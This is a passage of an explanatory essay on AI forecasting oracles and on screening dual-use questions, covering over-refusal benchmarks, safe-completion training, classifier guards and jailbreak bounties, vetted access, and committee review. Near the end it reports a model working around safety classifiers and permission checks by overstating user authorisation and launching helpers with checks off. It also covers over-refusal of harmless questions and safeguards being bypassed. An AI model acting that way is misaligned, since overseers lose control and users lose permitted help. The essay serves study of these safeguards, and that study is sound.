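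| Economy at the start | Years with a cut | Recessions in them | Years without a cut | Recessions in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Asked for the chance of a recession if the government cuts taxes, an accurate oracle says 50%. Asked for the chance if it doesn't, it says 32%. A minister who read these two numbers would conclude that the cut causes recessions. But if the government cut taxes in all 100 years there would be 35 recessions, and if it never did there would be 50. Both of the oracle's answers were correct, and they would lead the minister to do the wrong thing. (An oracle that wanted this result wouldn't even have to lie.)

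The question "If the government cuts taxes, will a recession follow?" is well posed, because people can check whether a recession followed the cut, and they annul the question if there was no cut. But the answer can mislead readers about the effect of the cut, since governments may cut taxes when a recession is already likely. "How much would a cut change the chance of a recession?" is about the effect itself, but it never resolves, because no one can observe the same year both with and without the cut. The earlier question about malaria and the price of bed nets can mislead in the same way as the first tax question, since governments may well halve the price where malaria is getting worse.

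Random assignment can separate a policy's effect from the conditions in which it is adopted. If chance decides who gets the policy, weak and strong years are, on average, equally common with and without it, so the difference in outcomes reflects the policy's effect. Drug trials assign patients this way, so "Will patients on the new drug outlive those on the old one in this trial?" is both well-posed and about cause and effect. Governments rarely assign tax policy at random, so questions about its effects can seldom be settled this way.

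Another is to add the hidden circumstances to the question. If the question covers only weak years, the oracle's forecast is 60% with the cut and 80% without it, and the minister draws the right conclusion. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes conversations in which experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested doing this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. Someone still has to think of the circumstances that matter. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has yet measured how well it works.

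AI systems may also be worse at the simpler, conditional kind of question. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, which lets a causal question resolve, at least inside the game.

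### What the rule excludes and what it lets through

Strictly applied, the rule removes questions of value. "Should we allow assisted dying?" has no source that settles it, and replacing it with "Will most voters approve in 2030?" changes the subject. The rule also removes open-ended requests for designs. Wu and colleagues did ask models to propose methods, but an AI had to mark the proposals against a list of criteria, with only moderate agreement between it and human markers. A garage generator is a bad answer to an open request and wouldn't be an answer to a well-posed question at all, so in that case the rule would have prevented the disaster, at the price of the electricity. (An asker with enough patience could still assemble a design from yes-or-no answers.)

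Long horizons cause a different difficulty. "Will the sea at Amsterdam be a metre higher in 2100?" can be well-posed, but nobody will know how good the forecast was until it's too late to use the information. Forecasters' track records come from questions about the next few months, and accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted which events would happen about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. A subject can also change faster than the record suggests. Alexander notes that human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating progress in AI, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance of an AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year.

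Requiring clear resolution criteria does little to prevent dangerous answers. The question "Will fewer than fifty soldiers be on duty at this border post on the night of 1 March, according to its own roster?" has fixed terms, a date and a source. "Will this government surrender within thirty days if we blockade its ports?" meets the same conditions if the asker defines surrender. Resolution criteria also don't prevent a forecast from changing the event it describes.

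The price of a forecast used to limit who could ask for one. A superforecasters' report can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and the startup Mantic has worked for the British government. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of its competitor Preseen, said he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. A general planning a blockade would also be more willing to act on an oracle's answer the better its record was.

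## Experiments on telling harmful questions from harmless ones

A general planning to blockade a port and the relief agency that will have to feed the city might both ask the oracle, in the same words, how long the port can hold out.

A dual-use question is one whose answer serves both harmless and harmful purposes, and most are fairly ordinary. A company's security staff want to know which flaws its web server has so they can fix them, and an intruder wants to know so he can get in. Someone who has lost a password asks how to recover an email account, and so does someone who wants to read an ex-partner's messages. A pharmacist, a worried daughter and a poisoner may all ask which common medicines are dangerous together.

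If a poisoner and a harmless person ask a question in the same words, a screen that sees only the words has to treat them alike. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about the dangers of certain medicines, and one of them is a poisoner. The screen can let all 10,000 have the answer or none. Reading the question more carefully won't help, because the poisoner's intention isn't in the text. The screen's designers can still ask whether the answer would do more good to the other 9,999 people than harm through the poisoner. Here it probably would, since the leaflet in each box already carries the warnings. But that is a judgement about the answer and how much it adds to what the poisoner could find elsewhere, rather than about the asker's intention.

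### Refusing the wrong people

A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless question. Some happen because the model reads the question crudely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which programmers ask when they want to stop a Python program. To count such mistakes, Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 harmless questions by hand for a test called XSTest, and Cui and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up to 80,000 for OR-Bench. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a main cause of the refusals in XSTest was that models reacted to particular words. Better reading can prevent these refusals, because the question itself contains enough information to show that it is harmless.

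Honest people who ask dual-use questions can try to help by saying who they are, but this can make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* finds that small models, which a court or law firm could run on its own computers, refused more questions about criminal law when the user stated a legal authority for asking. Campbell and colleagues (2026) found the same when people who defend computer systems said they had permission. The models may have learned that people who announce their authority are often about to ask for something forbidden. It would be sensible for a model to ignore such claims, since anyone can type them, but treating them as a bad sign means that a police lawyer gets less help if she explains herself.

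Explaining a question's purpose may work better than claiming a status. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a test built from questions that look harmful but have a verified harmless purpose, which the user makes clear over several turns. The models did not give in to users who merely insisted, but they responded to those who gave a real clarification. However, every purpose in the test is honest, so the test can't show how often a false explanation would also have worked.

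### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a sensitive question fully or to refuse it, depending on what the asker seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of this approach failing. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a question about the electrical equipment for setting off a fireworks mixture from a distance, but refused another version that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. It is hard to see how both decisions could be right, since the answer would have been equally useful or dangerous either way.

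Their replacement, safe completion, trains the model on what its answer contains. An automatic grader gives each answer a mark for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The model's reward is

r = h × s

If someone asks how thieves steal cars, a detailed manual might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and so earn 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, and earn 0.1. A broad description of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.7 and 1, and earn 0.7, so the model learns to answer that way. (These scores are invented, but OpenAI's rules do allow a broad overview of car theft and nothing more practical.) A stated purpose still counts. The model should refuse someone who says he wants to blow up a building, even if he asks for information it would give to anybody else.

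Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a newer model trained for safe completion. They used about 9,000 real ChatGPT questions on sensitive subjects, and another model graded four answers to each. In both comparisons, the model trained for safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use questions, and GPT-5 Thinking scored nine percentage points higher than o3 on these. Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 questions, mostly about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's rules or knowing which model had written each answer.

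| Model | Answers that reviewers judged safe | Times reviewers found it the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair gives the fairer comparison, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In that pair, safe-completion training improved safety a little and helpfulness a lot. On 620 questions related to biological weapons, the matched models were about equally safe, but the one trained for safe completion was more helpful by half a point on a four-point scale. On openly malicious questions about illegal activity, it was slightly less safe than the other model. The main benefit of the training is that the model can tell people more at about the same risk.

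When safe completion fails, the resulting answers seem to be less harmful. In the biological set, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. Reviewers still judged one answer in ten unsafe, and most of the questions came from ordinary users rather than from people trying hard to get around the model's safeguards. Some later researchers want to keep a firm refusal and improve the rest of the response. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes a way to make a model explain its refusal and offer a constructive alternative.

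### The same request in other words

If a model decides how to answer based on a question's content, rewording the question should make little difference. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 models in *OpenSafeIntent*. They built 115 sets of questions, each with a harmless, a malicious and a dual-use question about the same task. They also rephrased each dual-use question four times without changing its meaning, for a total of 805 questions.

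In 53% of the sets, the average model answered all five wordings of the dual-use question safely. In 21% it answered all five unsafely, and in 25% the safety of the answer depended on the wording. A screener who asked a model about a subject only once would therefore learn rather little about whether it handles that subject safely.

Graders judged 58% of answers unsafe when models kept to a general discussion of the subject, compared with 52% when models did what the user asked. Models may give general answers mostly to riskier questions, so this doesn't prove that vagueness makes answers less safe, but it is evidence that leaving out the steps isn't enough. An explanation of why a safeguard fails is useful to someone who wants to defeat it, even without instructions. The unsafe rate was 19% when models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. For a question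 about getting into an email account, this might mean taking the user through the provider's own recovery procedure.

Results also varied with the kind of request, but not in the way the preference for predictions over plans in the Oxford paper would suggest. Models most often stayed safe across all three versions of a task when it called for a plan or procedure, and did much worse when it called for an explanation or help finding a fault. This doesn't show that explanations are more dangerous than plans, but it suggests that models are more cautious with requests for steps. A screener who let explanations through unchecked would therefore be relaxing scrutiny where the models are already weakest.

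These percentages are rough. One model wrote the questions, and another graded the answers. On a sample of dual-use answers, the grader's harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while people's ratings differed from each other's by 0.56. Some of the apparent changes between wordings may therefore come from the grader.

### A separate screen

Anthropic has tested a different arrangement, in which separate programs called classifiers sort text into harmful and harmless. One classifier reads the question, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained theirs on examples that a model had written from a list of rules, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring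 restricted chemicals.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial product.

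Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone. It blocked 95% of a set of attacks, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 ordinary conversations, but they rose more for harmless questions about chemistry. A small average increase in refusals can therefore hide a much larger one for people who work near a forbidden subject.

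One of their experiments measures how much a screen can do with the question alone. They took a sample of the contestants' attempts and ran them against different combinations of defences. With ordinary safety training and no classifiers, about 14% succeeded. Adding the question classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Most of the benefit thus came from reading the question. These were the prototype's strict classifiers, but improved ones did even better while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. (The contestants had designed their attempts to beat the prototype, so they may have been easier for its successor to stop.)

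The remaining failures led Anthropic's researchers to stop judging questions and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain that a classifier can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one if it doesn't have the question. They replaced the question classifier with one that reads the question first and then monitors the answer in that context. This took more computation, so they added a lighter check that passes only suspicious exchanges on to the full classifier. In the final version, the lighter check uses internal calculations that the model already performs, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

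| System | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary questions refused | Added computing, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer judged separately | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Judged together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Judged together, after a cheap check | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cheap check on internal calculations | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. The gain in security is less certain, because the rates in the second column rest on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious failures. If judging question and answer together were no better than judging them separately, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first two rows about one time in four. The later systems' results point the same way, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. With a lot of effort, experts working outside the paid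 contest still found ways to defeat the third system across the whole range of forbidden questions.

Anthropic credits the final system with an 87% drop in refusals of harmless questions, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary questions. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from changes other than the new design.

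### Why most flagged questions are harmless

When malicious questions are rare, a screen that makes very few mistakes can still be wrong about nearly everyone it stops. If, in a hypothetical case, 100 of 10 million questions are malicious, a screen that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 malicious questions and about 50,000 harmless ones.

Malicious questions flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

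Harmless questions flagged: 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

Share of flagged questions that are malicious: 95 / 50,095 ≈ 0.2%

Anyone who assumed that a flagged question was malicious would be wrong more than 99% of the time. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged question, they would need nearly 4,200 hours to find the 95 malicious ones, and the screen would still have missed five others. Most flags are wrong because malicious questions are so rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million questions were malicious instead of 100, about 16% of the same screen's flags would be correct.

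The next table keeps the 100 malicious questions and the 95% success rate, and uses the refusal rates that Anthropic's researchers measured. It counts all those refusals as false refusals, which is nearly true if malicious questions are this rare.

| Harmless questions flagged | Number flagged out of 10 million | Malicious share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (2025 prototype) | 4.4 million | 0.002% |
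| 0.38% (2025 practical version) | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% (2026 system) | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% (imaginary) | 100 | 49% |

Even the 2026 system would be wrong about 98 of every 100 people it stopped. For half of the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in every 100,000 harmless questions.

A second screen can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, made its mistakes independently, and checked only the 50,095 flagged questions, it would flag about 90 malicious questions and 250 harmless ones. More than a quarter of the final flags would be correct. Real screens tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so a second one helps less than this. Cunningham and colleagues found that a check on the model's internal calculations agreed less with an outside classifier than two outside classifiers agreed with each other, which is a good reason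 to combine internal and outside checks.

How much the false flags matter depends on what happens after a question is flagged. A five-second delay for a second check would hardly bother 50,000 people. A shorter answer would bother some of them, and a refusal would bother more. Reporting people to the police would be indefensible at every rate in the table except perhaps the last, where about half of those reported would still be innocent.

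### What novices did with the answers

The harm done by the questions that get through depends on what people can do with the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the example. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

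The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. People who had them succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, added afterwards, having a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a more than doubled success rate.

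The trial was too small to be conclusive because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the sequence, but so few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It is still decent evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 didn't give undergraduates the skills of a virologist. The participants often had trouble getting accurate details out of the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Stopping such people from asking biology questions would probably have prevented little harm at the time, but false refusals would have burdened other users just as much as if the screen had been useful.

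The trial is much weaker evidence of the harm an answer can do now. Better models have come out since, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that make fewer errors. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were beginners, and a trained biologist could judge which suggestions were wrong and ask better follow-up questions. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a person acting alone would have to get.

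The novices' failure is even less reassuring when the oracle is far more capable than people. They failed largely because the known methods are hard to carry out, and such an oracle might find an easier one.

### What a question gives away

Uppaal and colleagues ran one test that comes close to pure question screening. They took the dual-use questions that each model had answered unsafely, showed the model only the question again, and asked whether it called for a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. In many cases the model chose a full answer, so it had missed the risk. In many others it recognised that the question needed care, although it had not taken that care when answering. GPT-5.4's mistakes were mostly of this second kind. Asking such a model to classify each question before answering might prevent some unsafe answers. The test doesn't measure how many harmless questions this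 step would restrict, because it used only questions that the models had already answered unsafely.

The subject of a question is the easiest thing to detect. Four people checked the subject labels in the 115 sets and agreed with every one, though confirming a label is easier than choosing it. A screen can also catch people who announce a harmful purpose and, as the fall from 14% to 2% shows, many attempts that resemble the ones it trained on. This protection is useful to a company that wants to keep its model off one narrow subject, and it has become cheap.

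These experiments don't cover the cases that most worry writers on oracles, such as the request for a garage generator. A harmful request can also be split into several innocent-looking questions. A better classifier or a longer list of rules can't distinguish a pharmacist from a poisoner if both type the same sentence, so somebody has to check the pharmacist's licence.

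## What AI companies do now: refused subjects and vetted access

AI companies have started using vetted access, which is similar to checking licences. They give approved people or organisations answers that the public can't get. Anthropic and OpenAI both give approved customers some kinds of help with computer security that they refuse the public, and Anthropic does the same in biology.

### One model under two names

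Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are two configurations of the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. If a vetted security tester and a member of the public type the same question, the same network could answer both, but what each gets depends on who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes successors, released in November, that work the same way.

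According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public version will look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs. It also won't write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw, or do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

In biology, Fable explains symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but it doesn't handle virology, toxicology, molecular design or professional drug research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of why it is hard to tell what such work is for. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone making a weapon could describe their work in much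 the same terms.

When one of Fable's classifiers blocks a question, users of Claude's website usually still get an answer. Fable passes the question to a less capable model (Opus 4.8 for computer security, Opus 5 for biology) and tells the user. The newsletter Natural20 reported in June that developers who connected their own software to Fable got a refusal unless they set up the handover themselves. OpenAI's models either refuse or give the kind of partial answer that safe-completion training rewards.

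Handing a question to a weaker model has an advantage over refusing it, because the company doesn't have to decide whether the person asking has a bad purpose. Someone with an innocent question still gets a decent answer, and someone with a bad purpose gets only what the weaker model can do. But the weaker model has to be capable enough to be useful without being dangerous.

The Opus models have restrictions too. In July 2026, Anthropic divided the computer-security work blocked on these models into two kinds. The first, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, has almost no honest use, and customers couldn't get it unblocked through the ordinary application. The second, such as writing exploits, has honest uses as well as harmful ones, and customers could apply for vetting to have the block adjusted.

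### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI calls its security programme Daybreak. Under the default safeguards, GPT-6 Astra helps with threat modelling, code review and patching but refuses more advanced requests. In late November 2026, OpenAI described two levels of approval on its help page. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and controlled research on vulnerabilities.

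Astra refuses less only inside an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red, and Blue approval alone has no effect. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for each request. Blue does reduce refusals on some of OpenAI's other models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red. The approval an asker needs therefore depends on the model as well as the question, which makes sense if the danger depends on how good the answer is.

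After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's programming app each user then has to turn on a setting that is off by default. A tester writing emails therefore does so under the ordinary safeguards. Some requests still fail after approval, even under Red.

### What applicants have to show

Anthropic's scheme for computer security has had three tiers since October, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood at the beginning of December.

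| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but now slower |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

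An individual needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. For the Red Team tier it must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, advertise its services publicly and show a recent contract, report or client reference.

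Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days.

Both companies try to stop approved customers from passing their access on, because one careless customer with a public website could otherwise open the model to unvetted users. OpenAI bans resale and any use in products for outsiders. Anthropic lets a security firm use the model for clients if the firm gets separate approval and gives clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

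Approved customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data, and people may review conversations that its automatic systems flag. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, as well as any request with a stated malicious purpose, so the wording of a question still matters after vetting. But Anthropic is preparing a system in which large customers keep the data themselves and, by default, do the human review. This suits a bank that worries about privacy, but it is a weak check if the customer's own managers are misusing the model.

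Biology has a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up with the US government. Approval in one subject doesn't loosen the safeguards in the other.

### Moving the rule from the question to the asker

In April 2026, OpenAI moved from restricting what its models would do in computer security towards verifying who could use the most sensitive functions, the Korean outlet Digital Today reported. Security firms had complained that earlier models refused their questions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company added new levels of identity verification to a programme it had launched in February, along with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less.

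Safe completion doesn't work for a security tester who needs a working exploit, because a thief could use the same exploit. When the company can't tell the two apart from the question or the answer, it has to find out who is asking.

Suppose 9,000 security staff and 1,000 intruders ask for the same exploit (these numbers are invented). If a vetting process approves 90% of the staff and 5% of the intruders, 8,150 people get the exploit, and 50 of them, or 0.6%, are intruders. If everybody got it, 10% would be intruders. But vetting also refuses 900 of the security staff, and the 50 approved intruders now have a model whose safeguards the company has deliberately loosened.

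Vetting also makes people easier to trace, because it attaches a real name to each account. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compares vetting to the checks banks make on their customers. A bank identifies each customer, learns what is normal for that customer, and watches the risky ones more closely.

Vetting shuts out honest people who lack the right credentials. A gifted researcher who works alone can't get beyond Anthropic's lowest tier or OpenAI's Blue, and a two-person firm that opened last month can't yet meet Anthropic's conditions for small firms. Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic could also turn an organisation away because of the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access, or a customer base that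 is mainly military, intelligence or police. These are reasonable worries, but an honest applicant can do little about them.

Impersonation is a problem too. Anthropic reports that rivals who want to copy its models by training on their answers often use thousands of fake accounts. These are ordinary accounts, not vetted ones, but they show how much effort people will put into getting access. Someone who steals an approved tester's login bypasses the ID check, which is presumably why both tiers above Defense require phishing-resistant login methods. The model itself adds little protection. Anthropic's system card tests found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of permission it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

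### Who decides who may ask

A company that vets askers gains power over them, and some of its criteria are subjective. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, so it judges merit as well as risk. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm that relies on the model could lose part of its business this way while its competitors keep their access.

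Governments can also take over the decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, and Fable didn't return until 1 July.

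Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restriction, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the restriction took a tool away from defenders without hindering attackers. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless programming work. In September it let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, so most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a trick to get became an ordinary feature within three months.

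### Figures from live use

Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Most of the requests that triggered them were probably harmless, since attackers are rare.

Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that a trick that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. It launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked, then relaxed the rules. It has since reported three reductions in blocking.

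| Announced | What fell | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Biology questions that Fable 5 handed over, in testing | About 85% |
| September 2026 | Security interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, from Fable 5 to 5.1 | About 60% |
| November 2026 | All blocks, from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, in early testing | About 55% |

The November figure combines a fall of about 60% in computer security and 40% in biology, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The announcements give the size of each fall but not the remaining rate, so outsiders can't work out how many people the company still turns away. A fall also doesn't prove that the classifiers have become more accurate, because part of the September reduction came from a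 rule change that allowed the search for flaws.

In an outside test in June 2026, the pseudonymous author seconds0 put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and its safeguards blocked 43. All 43 were among the 75 questions outside mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, a rate of 57% for that group. Fable blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology. Opus 4.8 answered every question. The test was small, used exam questions rather than ordinary traffic, and came before the August change, but its results are consistent with Anthropic's statement that the company had blocked nearly all of biology.

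Complaints from security researchers are easy to find, but there is no way to count them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that once Claude had objected to something in a conversation, it might reject even a simple follow-up, and researchers had to start again. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude, for defensive work, how a worm stole credentials from people who used Claude Code. Claude refused to discuss it and linked to the application form.

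Approved members of Anthropic's programme can appeal a block they think was mistaken by sending in the details for staff to review, according to a company email that Fintable (2026) posted in September. For appeals, OpenAI asks customers to contact its support team. Neither company's programme page gives the number of applications, rejections or successful appeals, or how many approved members it has expelled for misuse. Membership figures are scarce too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic scheme for defenders, had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Without the number expelled, outsiders can't estimate the share of intruders among approved members, which was 5% in the invented example.

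### Misuse that nobody notices

The figures above include only the questions that the screens stopped. A question that gets past them looks like any other allowed question in the company's records. The company finds out only if another check catches it, a researcher reports the trick, or a victim traces an attack back to the model. Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity way round Fable 5.1's safeguards, after tests by its own staff and outside organisations. That is useful to know, but someone who had found one and wanted to use it would have no reason to report it.

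Live use is even less informative about an oracle far more capable than its screen. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI systems than the model they guard, and so far they have mostly dealt with people who want something from the model, rather than a model trying to get past them. In a few exceptions during internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic estimates that these workarounds, together with a few cases of the model launching helper programs with the checks turned off, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but it could count only the ones it caught. It also found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it writes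 in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

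## What committees that review questions and research have done

Companies currently decide for themselves which questions their models answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested some alternatives in 2012. The owner of an oracle could publish every question before anyone designs the oracle, or put questions to a vote and ask only those that, say, nine-tenths of voters approve. The people asking could instead end each question with a request not to answer if the answer would be very disruptive.

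Publishing the list of permitted questions before the oracle exists would stop its owner from privately asking how to corner the wheat market, and would give outsiders time to object. But the people writing the list can't foresee the follow-up questions. If the oracle is asked which of 50 compounds is most likely to slow Alzheimer's disease and picks number 31, a doctor would then want to know why number 30, a close relative, did worse. The owner could publish a tree of follow-ups in advance, but if every answer is yes or no and each leads to a different next question, ten rounds need 1,023 questions and twenty need over a million.

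Some questions also do harm as soon as they are published. If a government announces that it will ask whether a named bank is solvent, depositors may withdraw their money before the question is answered.

### Nine-tenths approval

A nine-tenths rule lets slightly more than a tenth of the voters block any question. In a committee of 20, three opponents are enough. The table shows how often a question would pass if each member decided independently.

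| Chance that each member approves | Chance that at least 18 of 20 approve |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 92% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 67% | 2% |

If one member in ten wrongly objects to a harmless question, the committee refuses it about a third of the time. The rule is good at stopping dangerous questions when a fair number of members can see the danger, since a question that worries one member in five usually fails. If each member has only a 1% chance of noticing the danger, as might have happened with the garage generator, the question almost always passes. (Real committees talk before they vote, so one alert member might persuade the others.)

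A vote of the whole public would also let a large majority approve questions that hurt a small minority. A group that makes up 4% of the population couldn't block a question about how best to move it off its land.

### Leaving it to the oracle

Asking the oracle not to give a disruptive answer has an advantage over a list or a vote, because the oracle knows the answer. The request might have caught the generator that could be turned into a bomb. However, it leaves the oracle to decide how much disruption is too much, and the oracle might also withhold a safe design for a fusion generator because cheap fusion power would ruin oil companies and several governments.

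Asking an oracle to withhold some answers also gives a dishonest one an excuse to withhold anything it chooses. Even an honest oracle would reveal information by refusing, as database auditors did when they looked at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse a query.

### The bird flu papers

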